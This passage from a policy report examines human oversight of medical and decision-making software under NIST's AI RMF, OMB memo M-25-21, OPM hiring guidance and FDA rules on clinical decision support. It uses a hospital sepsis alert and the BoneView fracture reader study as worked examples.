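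The framework doesn't name any jobs, so each hospital has to assign the roles itself. A hospital that buys its sepsis alert from a supplier could divide them as follows. The owner is the chief medical information officer, a doctor in charge of clinical software.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they record | When others review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the alert, and at what threshold | Sepsis committee, with an executive's signature | Risk tolerance, local test results, reasons | Every year and before each major update |
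| Whether to act on an alert | The patient's nurse or doctor | Time of response, reason for any dismissal | Monthly, from a sample |
| Whether to treat a patient the software didn't flag | The patient's doctor | The diagnosis and the time of treatment | Monthly, for every sepsis case |
| Whether to pause the alert | Nursing supervisor on duty, or the owner | Time, reason, wards informed | Within a day |
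| Whether to restart or retire it | Sepsis committee | The fault, the fix, plans for screening without it | At the next committee meeting |

The clinician at the bedside can override the software for one patient but shouldn't be able to disable it for all patients. The nursing supervisor can pause it because faults also happen overnight, when no committee is available. Restarting it is less urgent, so it can wait for people who have the evidence. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals in the EU to appoint competent overseers. In the United States, the FDA may also regulate the software as a medical device, depending on its function.

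The third row is the easiest to forget because a log of alerts does not include the patients the software missed. The owner has to find them by comparing the log with every sepsis diagnosis in the hospital's records.

A risk tolerance gives the committee limits to compare the results with. Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 20 of whom develop sepsis. The committee decides that the alert may miss at most a quarter of those 20 and may produce at most eight alerts for each correct one. The low threshold in the earlier example meets both limits because it misses four patients and produces about seven alerts for each correct one. The higher threshold misses eight patients, so the committee would reject it.

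Each month, the owner checks whether the software missed more than five of the 20 patients. If its true miss rate stays at 20%, the count will exceed five by chance in about one month out of five, and at least once in more than nine years out of ten. Pooling three months of cases lowers the chance of a false alarm only to about 13% per quarter. After a breach, the owner should therefore read the records of the missed patients, and the committee should not switch the software off because of one bad month.

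A technical fault needs a quicker response. If laboratory results stop reaching the software, it may stop issuing alerts, and ward staff would see nothing wrong. At the low threshold's 114 alerts a month, two days without any would almost never happen by chance. But two days is too long to wait when patients may have sepsis, so the technical team should monitor the flow of data directly and call the supervisor when it stops.

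### What gives a voluntary framework force

Colorado tried to give private companies a legal reason to follow the AI RMF. Its AI Act of 2024 required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this by running a risk management programme consistent with the framework. A Colorado bank could have used a record of who could override its loan scores as evidence in its defence.

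The state repealed the Act before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law gives consumers rights, and requires transparency and documentation, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programme among the requirements the legislature removed, so the framework no longer has a role in the law.

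Texas offers a narrower incentive to follow NIST's guidance. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The Act mainly covers intentional misuse of AI, so it gives a bank little reason to improve its loan officers' reviews of automated decisions.

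Federal agencies have binding rules of their own. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, credit or health. Agencies must:

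- test such a system before using it
- assess its likely impact, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it and a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor its performance
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
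- let users and the public give feedback.

M-25-21 gives legal force to practices similar to those in NIST's framework, but not to the framework itself, which it doesn't mention. An agency that had worked through GOVERN and MAP would already have much of the material needed to comply, though it could also comply without using them.

Memo M-25-21 presumes that software for diagnosing patients or assessing their risk is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions. A sepsis alert in a federal veterans' hospital would probably qualify, but the memo does not apply to private hospitals.

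Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or safely stop using the software. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems. That may have been right in some cases, since one of the Energy Department's systems was Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. The health, justice and homeland security departments had published no update.

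These inventories record whether an agency has a training programme or an appeal process, but not how many errors its staff catch, so a reader can't tell whether oversight works any better at an agency with complete entries than at NASA.

### When review takes a system out of the rules

An agency can avoid the minimum practices by concluding that the software is not a principal basis for its decisions, and human review can help it reach that conclusion. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026), from the government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advises that software which summarises job applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and bases the decision on them. If officials sign off on the software's output without checking the record, or give written reasons that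 merely repeat the software's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

OPM's test is similar to the Dutch data protection authority's account of meaningful intervention, and it is a good way to assess each decision. But it gives agencies an incentive to claim that their reviewers are independent, because agencies that do so no longer have to carry out the testing and monitoring that might show otherwise. OPM reduces this problem by asking agencies to check accuracy through sampling when software reviews applicants' eligibility. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, worries that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without receiving the label.

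OPM's advice covers only hiring. A veterans' hospital might make the same argument about its sepsis alert, because a doctor examines each flagged patient before ordering treatment, but that would overlook the patients the software misses. No alert prompts anyone to examine them, so they may go untreated without any independent review.

Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a required practice if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security used to require human oversight of any AI used for significant or final decisions, and now requires it only for high-impact uses. The department's chief AI officer can waive any of the department's own requirements,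 but not those set by OMB or by law.

A staff shortage may weaken oversight more than any waiver. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was speaking about AI tasks in general and did not propose dropping review of high-impact decisions. Still, an agency that can't afford reviewers for its IT tools may struggle to find them for benefit claims. At the same event, a Customs and Border Protection official disagreed and wanted to keep people in the loop.

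### A revision with no date

NIST says it is revising the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

The revision could affect oversight because GOVERN 3.2 is in a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 3.2 itself is not about that subject, so NIST could keep it under a new heading or move it elsewhere. If NIST deleted the category, the framework would lose the only GOVERN subcategory that mentions oversight. A hospital whose policies or contracts cite "GOVERN 3.2" should also describe the duty in words, in case the number changes.

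The next version may also have a different name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, existing documents keep their wording, and the order doesn't change which technologies federal law covers. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that NIST updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under that name.

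### Paperwork and pass marks

A common worry is that frameworks like this one produce documents without making anyone safer, and the wording of the AI RMF gives that some support. Fifteen of MAP's 18 subcategories call for the organisation to document something, and none of the framework's 72 subcategories contains a numerical limit. As under Article 14, a bank could have complete paperwork while its officers caught very few errors.

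MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It calls for evidence that a system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed a tolerance the organisation chooses. The original Epic model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases in the independent test. A hospital that had set its limit for missed cases at 70% could have said the model was within its tolerance, although other evidence might still have shown it to be unsafe.

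NIST has good reasons not to set the numbers itself. The framework has to serve both a hospital that screens for sepsis and a bank that copies figures from payslips, and no single error rate would suit both. A two-doctor clinic can't afford the independent assessors that a national bank can, and it may benefit more from following six subcategories properly than from filling in all 72.

These reasons don't count against requiring an organisation to choose its own numbers. NIST could extend MAP 3.5 so that organisations state, before they use a system, what share of wrong outputs overseers should correct and what share of right outputs overseers may overturn, and then measure both. The bank could do this with its planted-error test. Someone outside the team that runs the system could approve the targets, so that managers don't choose figures they already meet.

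A hospital would find this test harder to run than a bank would, because planting a false sepsis case on a real ward could divert staff from patients who need them. The hospital could instead study real dismissals or run the test in a simulation, although staff in a simulation would know they were being watched. In the earlier example, staff wrongly dismissed one of 16 correct alerts. At about 16 correct alerts a month, the hospital would need roughly two years of records to estimate that share to within two and a half percentage points, unless it pooled its results with other hospitals that use the same software.

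## FDA: when a clinician's review keeps software outside device regulation

A hospital that follows NIST's framework sets its own limits for missed sepsis cases and false alerts. If the sepsis software is a medical device, its manufacturer may also have to satisfy the FDA before selling it. US law exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation, but only if the developer intends clinicians to be able to check the basis for its recommendations.

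The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law journal article, describes the change as an attempt to end confusion over which medical software the FDA could regulate. Some of the excluded software was arguably already outside the FDA's authority, either because it didn't fit the definition of a device or because the First Amendment limits the regulation of software.

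### The four criteria

The test applies to each function of a product separately. A function falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
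3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on any of them when they diagnose or treat a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's input data. The FDA defines "medical information about a patient" as the kind of information clinicians normally tell each other and whose relevance they already understand. A radiologist's written report of a suspicious lesion qualifies, but the mammogram itself does not, because it is an image. A single blood glucose result also qualifies, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor does not, because it is a pattern. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between a single result and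 a pattern.

Under the third criterion, the user must be a health care professional, which includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Software that advises patients or their families is a device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some of it. Software that replaces or directs a professional's judgment also fails this criterion.

Congress let the FDA regulate some software even if it meets all four criteria. The exemption doesn't cover software in the highest-risk class of devices. After giving notice and taking comments, the health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

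### What the clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion requires more than a doctor who is free to disagree. In its guidance, as reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- the intended use, including which professionals and patients the software is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
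- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

Developers may use another method if it enables the same review. The FDA expects a plain-language account even when the software is complex or proprietary. It does not ask for every factor and its weight, the information SCHUFA withheld as a trade secret.

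Two of the agency's examples show that disclosure can determine whether software is regulated as a device. Both describe software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer software meets the fourth criterion because it supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression software provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, so the FDA treats it as a device.

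Software trained on a large dataset can still be a device if doctors lack this information. Another example is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device because doctors can't see which parts of the patient's record it uses, which variables drove its suggestions, or whether the developer validated it on separate data. They also don't know the mix of sites, ethnic groups and breast densities in the data, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

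That concern is realistic. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's sepsis software performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A doctor at a cancer centre would need to know this before trusting a low score.

The FDA has somewhat relaxed the disclosures it recommends. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. A nurse may well learn more from a short, clear summary than from a long, technical one. But she can't check a particular recommendation against a summary that says only that the software uses a statistical model trained on hospital records, even if that description is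 accurate.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software failed it by giving a single specific recommendation, producing a risk score for a disease, or supporting a time-critical decision. The FDA was worried about automation bias, reasoning that people are more likely to accept a single answer than the first item on a list, and that in an emergency they have too little time to consider anything else.

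The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026. The 29 January version makes one small correction, deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion.

The new guidance relaxes the rule on single recommendations. Suppose a guideline offers several antibiotics for an infection, but a patient's allergies and kidney disease rule out all but one. Under the 2022 guidance, software that named only that drug was a device, so developers had a reason to pad the list with drugs no doctor should choose. Now the FDA exercises enforcement discretion if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements, such as review before sale, but it has not conceded that the law excludes the software, and it could change its policy without Congress.

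The earlier preference for lists had weak support in any case, because in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, ranked lists seemed to make US radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*, the FDA removed the sentence that automatically excluded risk scores and now includes a risk score among its examples of enforcement discretion. The inputs must still have an established relevance to the recommendation. If a developer found that the time of day when patients book appointments predicts heart disease, a score using it would probably not qualify, however accurate, because a doctor would have no medical reasoning to check.

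The FDA now considers time pressure and the degree of automation under the fourth criterion, when judging whether a clinician has a realistic opportunity to review the recommendation, rather than when judging whether urgent advice counts as a recommendation at all. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation.

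Some of the FDA's examples fall into pairs that show where it draws the line.

| Can stay outside device regulation | Regulated as a device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates long-term cardiovascular risk | Estimates cardiovascular risk in the next 24 hours | Time to review |
| Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the studies | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | Access to the basis |
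| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Urgency and a specific instruction |
| Suggests next steps from a radiologist's written report | Finds abnormalities in the scan itself | Type of input |

In the cardiovascular pair, both programs might use the same blood pressure and cholesterol results. A doctor who sees a high ten-year risk can check the inputs, repeat a test and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to act before taking those steps.

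The two examples don't settle the cases between them. Software that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days allows some time for review, but less if the doctor sees the score an hour before discharge. National Law Review's *FDA issues final guidance clinical decision support technology implications software* pointed out that the 2022 guidance did not define a time-critical decision. A developer whose product predicts events between a day and a decade away would do better to consider when clinicians will see the result than how far ahead it predicts.

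### The sepsis alert is a device

The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and generates an alarm. The hospital's sepsis alert fits this description closely. The main obstacle to keeping it outside device regulation is time, because staff who have an hour or two to respond can't also work through the basis of the score.

The alert might also fail the first criterion, depending on its data. Vital signs that a nurse records at separate visits generally don't form a pattern. According to another of the FDA's examples, software does analyse a pattern when it reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to spot a deteriorating patient. Two sepsis alerts with identical screens could therefore differ on this criterion if only one uses data from a bedside monitor.

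A fuller explanation would not give the clinician more time to review the software's output. Replacing the alarm with a score in the patient's record probably wouldn't either, if the score still warned of sepsis within hours. Even with more time, a clinician could not check the result against a definitive test for sepsis, because none exists. PulmCCM calls this a fundamental limitation of all such tools in *FDA approves EMR embedded sepsis*.

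Other functions in the same product may still be exempt. Once a doctor has diagnosed sepsis, the software could offer a set of orders that follows clinical guidelines, like the critical care order sets that the FDA lists as exempt. The FDA would then assess the alert but not the order set.

Many suppliers have sold sepsis software without FDA review, presenting it as general decision support, according to MedCity News (2026). The guidance doesn't bind them, and they may argue that the statute exempts their products. But the FDA's position on urgent alarms has been clear since 2022, so a hospital should ask its supplier whether the agency has cleared the alert and for which patients.

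The FDA has reviewed some sepsis products, first authorising Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore and then, in spring 2026, clearing Bayesian Health's continuous monitoring system. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian's software reads laboratory results, vital signs, medications and other data from the patient's record, and displays a flag such as "sepsis risk high". Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), a copy of the FDA's record, states that the software has not been validated for children, maternity patients, people within 90 minutes of surgery or unstabilised trauma patients. A nurse on a maternity ward would therefore have no good reason to be reassured by the absence of a flag.

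Software in the FDA's sepsis category may sound alarms, but staff are not supposed to rely on it alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis. Clinicians have to use their own judgment regardless of whether the software is classified as a device. If it is, the FDA also examines it.

### The dispute over the FDA's limits

Most published criticism of the 2022 guidance came from people who thought the FDA regulated too much. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the third criterion, which does not mention risk scores, urgency or the number of options, requires only that software support or provide recommendations. The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson made a similar argument in BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, adding that the limits restricted both developers and the doctors who use their products to choose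 treatments. Senator Bill Cassidy also objected in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

The critics had a good case on the wording of the third criterion. A doctor who tells a colleague "I'd give her this drug" has made a recommendation, even without naming an alternative and even in an emergency. The critics' case on urgency as a whole is weaker, because the fourth criterion requires software to enable independent review, and a person with two minutes can't review much. The FDA moved time pressure to the fourth criterion, which kept its most important limit and gave that limit a firmer legal basis.

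Developers also have a practical reason to want the exemption, because clearance can take more than a year. Bayesian applied on 6 March 2025 and received clearance almost 14 months later, on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). That wait may be reasonable for an alarm that nurses must act on at once, but it would be hard to justify for software that finds the relevant page of a hypertension guideline, which a doctor could look up in a book. Delaying a useful product by a year can also harm patients.

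The FDA's stated aim in 2026 was partly economic. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made the changes without first seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. Doctors and nurses could have told the FDA how much time they have to read a study report or check a risk score. They can still comment, but the agency may not act on their comments until it next revises the guidance.

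The boundary is likely to remain contested as developers build medical products on language models. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asking the agency not to treat software outside the statutory definition as a device. The developer of a chatbot that lists treatment options with links to the studies might seek the exemption. The links would let a doctor check whether the advice is sound, but not how the model arrived at it.

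### Intended review and actual review

The exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and nobody has to show that clinicians actually do it. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the studies or guidelines behind the advice. That expectation may never be tested, because a developer who concludes that its product meets the criteria can sell it without the agency's agreement.

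The cancer software could stay outside device regulation even if no oncologist ever opened one of its study reports. Other tests of human review, such as those for Uber's fraud decisions and for US federal hiring, depend more on what happened in practice.

Few oncologists may have time to review the basis for a software recommendation. Suppose the software ranks drugs for a patient using 30 studies, and each takes ten minutes to read critically. Reading them all would take five hours. Reading only the three closest matches would take half an hour, which is longer than many appointments. Most doctors would probably read the summary and compare the top drug with what they would have prescribed anyway. That is a useful check on the conclusion, but the statute describes a review of its basis.

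The doctors who most need advice may also be the least able to review it. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone* (2017) raised this problem soon after the law passed. Decision support gives ordinary doctors access to the best doctors' knowledge, but ordinary doctors will rely on it more, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. A developer can specify the intended users, but that doesn't ensure they have enough experience to review the advice.

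The fourth criterion also concerns only the recommendations that software presents, so it doesn't cover errors of omission. The FDA treats warnings about drug interactions as exempt if doctors can check their basis, but doctors get no warning to check if the software's database lacks the interaction.

The four criteria also don't consider how often the software is wrong or how much harm an error would do. A mediocre program with full documentation may be exempt even if it helps choose chemotherapy, whereas an accurate one is a device if it doesn't show the basis for its recommendations. The health secretary can withdraw the exemption based on the severity of potential harm, but only after a formal process, and patients may already have been harmed by then.

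The FDA's approach is still defensible. It encourages developers to disclose data and methods that they might otherwise keep secret, and hospitals can use that information when deciding what to buy. A rule based on clinicians' actual behaviour would be awkward to apply, because the same program could count as a device on a rushed ward but not on a quiet one. Developers can't control a hospital's staffing, and they need to know before launch which rules apply.

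A better test would still focus on the product but require evidence that users can catch its errors. The FDA now recommends disclosing studies that validate the algorithm. Such studies can show how often the algorithm is right without showing whether doctors notice when it is wrong. The agency could also recommend a study that gives typical users the disclosed information, a normal amount of time and some recommendations with planted errors. If they caught only one error in ten, it would be hard to argue that the software enables independent review.

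Developers would probably object that the statute requires no such study, as they did to the 2022 limits. The words "for the purpose of enabling" give the FDA some room to ask whether the information serves that purpose, but a court might disagree. Until the agency or Congress acts, a hospital can run the study itself, and it has the most reason to do so for exempt software because the FDA has not examined it. In the EU, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the output doesn't take medical software out of the high-risk category.

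## FDA review of software together with its user

Decision support software that falls outside the exemption is a medical device, and its manufacturer usually needs FDA authorization before selling it. If a radiologist ignores a correct mark on a scan or follows a wrong one, the patient benefits little from the software's accuracy. For some products, the FDA therefore wants results from tests of people using the software.

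### Risk levels, device classes and routes to market

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities that includes the FDA, proposed grading software as a medical device (SaMD) by how serious the patient's condition is and what part the software's output plays in the decision. The table in FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* shows the resulting levels, from I, the lowest impact on patients or public health, to IV, the highest.

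| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output "drives" management if it guides the next step, for example by picking out early signs of a disease, and "informs" management if it only adds to the information a clinician can consider. A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to examine the patient would probably be level III, while software that made the diagnosis itself would be level IV.

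The lower grade makes sense only if the clinician catches some of the software's errors, which is an optimistic assumption for users like the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. A manufacturer can also lower its product's grade by describing the output more modestly.

These levels are not legal categories in the United States, where the FDA sorts devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Class I devices carry the least risk, and most can go on sale without FDA review. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of product, such as a specified test. Class III contains the devices with the highest risk. There are three main routes to market:

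- Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. Most Class II devices that need review take this route.
- The De Novo route is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. Later products can then use it as theirs.
- Premarket approval is for Class III devices, and the manufacturer has to provide its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

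FDA reviewed Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo pathway and Bayesian Health's sepsis software through 510(k). According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the 510(k) predicate for an AI product can be a device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

That document, from January 2025, details what manufacturers of AI devices should submit, but it is only a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. No final version appears to have followed. Manufacturers have reason to read the recommendations even before they are final, because they draw on the FDA's experience of reviewing AI devices.

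On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of SaMD, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

### Naming the user and the software's role

In a statement of intended use, the manufacturer says who should use the software, on which patients and for what purpose. The draft gives an invented example of software that screens for "Disease X" from a heart tracing. The software is for patients over 22, and clinicians should combine its results with their own judgment. A positive result may call for further examination, while a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. The last instruction addresses errors of omission, in which a doctor fails to act because the software did not flag a problem.

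The statement can also set the order in which the user works. Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0* reproduces the FDA's summary for a mammogram program that went through premarket approval. Under the program's instructions, the radiologist first reads each case in the usual way and only then looks at what the software marked. This resembles the proposal that people record their own judgment before they see the output. However, a radiologist with a long queue may skip the first reading.

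Under the draft, manufacturers should also explain how much the software automates compared with current practice, what training users need, and who can change settings such as alert thresholds. The labelling should give the software's accuracy for important groups of patients, its known limitations, and what its output means. If a hospital can choose between thresholds, users should be able to tell which one is active. Otherwise, a nurse who moves between two hospitals could assume that the absence of an alert means the same thing at both, even if one hospital's software misses twice as many cases as the other's.

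The FDA acknowledges that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, and that a badly designed explanation can mislead them. The draft therefore asks manufacturers to test explanations and visual displays with the people who will use them.

### Testing whether users understand the output

Usability testing checks whether people can find, understand and apply the information that software gives them. If a mistake in a task could cause serious harm, the FDA calls the task critical and expects a formal test, known as human factors validation. For a sepsis alert, critical tasks might include noticing the flag, knowing that a patient without a flag may still have sepsis, and recognising that the software has stopped receiving laboratory results.

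The FDA's general guidance on human factors recommends that these tests include at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one nurse in ten would misread a display, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of the 15 nurses in a test would misread it (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Tests of this size often reveal confusing screens, but they can't reliably estimate how often less common mistakes happen.

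A person can also fully understand an output and still be wrong to accept it, as the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests. Researchers have to compare people's answers with the correct ones to find out whether the software improves decisions.

Software that helps clinicians interpret images is usually tested in a reader study, in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. The FDA's draft describes such studies as the typical primary evidence for these products. A standalone test compares the software's output with the correct answer, without involving a clinician. Under the draft, standalone results should get more emphasis as a device becomes more autonomous, and some products need both kinds of test.

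### A fracture detector with and without its readers

BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, highlights possible fractures on X-rays while a clinician reviews them. Gleamer's *BoneView 510(k) Summary* (2022) covers the first version, and its *BoneView 1.1-US 510(k) Summary* (2023) covers an update that used the first version as its predicate. The software is in Class II, and the binding special controls for this type of product require the manufacturer to show that the intended users perform better with the software than without it.

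Innolitics summarises the study in the FDA's records. Twenty-four clinical readers each read 480 existing cases, from patients aged 21 to 93, both with and without BoneView, for a total of 23,040 readings. Gleamer also tested the software alone on a separate set of 8,918 X-rays. Innolitics gives standalone results at two settings, one that marks only clearer fractures and one that also marks doubtful ones. Sensitivity is the share of fractures found, and specificity is the share of cases without a fracture that the reader or software cleared.

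| Who read the X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 64.8% | 90.6% |
| Readers with BoneView | 75.2% | 95.6% |
| BoneView alone, clearer fractures only | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| BoneView alone, doubtful fractures included | 92.8% | 81.1% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 emergency patients have a fracture. At the study's rates, readers working alone would find about 130 of the fractures and wrongly report a fracture in 75 of the other patients. With BoneView, readers would still make the final decision, but they would find about 150 of the fractures and wrongly report one in only 35 of the other patients.

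The software alone found more fractures than the readers did with its help. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different X-rays, and the 480 cases may have been harder. But if the software performed as well on those cases, readers must have dismissed or overlooked many of its correct marks. The study shows that BoneView helps readers, but not that readers using BoneView do better than BoneView alone.

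An average gain can also hide harm to some patients. Readers probably made fewer false reports partly because they were reassured when the software marked nothing, and the same reassurance could make them overlook a fracture that it missed. Suppose, with invented figures that match the study's totals, that the software marks 850 of 1,000 fractures:

| | Found by readers alone | Found with the software |
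|---|---|---|
| 850 fractures the software marks | 573 | 707 |
| 150 fractures the software misses | 75 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 648 | 752 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 64.8% to 75.2%, but readers miss 30 more of the unmarked fractures. The eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues found this kind of loss in breast screening. Manufacturers could reveal this loss by reporting readers' results separately for cases the software gets right and cases it gets wrong.

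The confidence intervals in the summary also look too narrow. The 95% interval for unaided sensitivity is 64.0% to 65.6%. By the usual formula, that precision would take at least 12,000 independent readings of fractures, but the same 24 people read the same 480 cases, giving only 11,520 unaided readings of any kind. The calculation probably treated related observations as independent. In its later draft, the FDA warns against this mistake when a test includes several observations of one patient. The improvement is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but the 10.4-point figure is not exact.

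Gleamer ran no new reader study for the update, which the FDA cleared on 2 March 2023. According to Innolitics, the company relied on the original study and tested the software alone on 2,000 children's X-rays, with results comparable to those for adults. This approach is sensible if clinicians use the software's marks the same way for every patient. But children's bones have growth plates, which an inexperienced reader can mistake for fractures, so the adult study may not predict how much the software helps with children.

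The choice of cases matters for other products too. RevealAI-Lung scores how likely a lung nodule is to be cancer. Innolitics reports that in the product's reader study, radiologists' ability to distinguish malignant from benign nodules rose from 0.538 without the software to 0.719 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The near-chance score without the software suggests that these nodules were unusually hard to judge from the scans, so the software may add less on a hospital's ordinary mix of nodules.

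Software can also appear more accurate if it rejects difficult cases. The FDA's draft gives the example of two phone apps for skin disease that use the same model, one of which rejects more photographs as too poor to analyse. If the model is right for 95% of 900 easy photographs and 60% of 100 hard ones, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If the stricter app rejects 80 of the hard ones, its accuracy on the rest is 94.2%, but staff have to diagnose those 80 patients without its help. The draft recommends a worst-case check that counts every rejected photograph as an error, which would lower the figure to 86.7%.

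### The performance of the human-AI team

The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice in October 2021. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now refers readers to the international version, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Its seventh principle is to assess "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation".

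Under this principle, manufacturers consider users' skills, users' understanding of the output and its limits, the device's autonomy, and the potential for overreliance. They consider both normal use and foreseeable misuse in the setting where people will use the product. Testing users on old X-rays in a quiet room meets only part of this principle. For a sepsis alert, a realistic test would include interruptions, several patients at once and late laboratory results.

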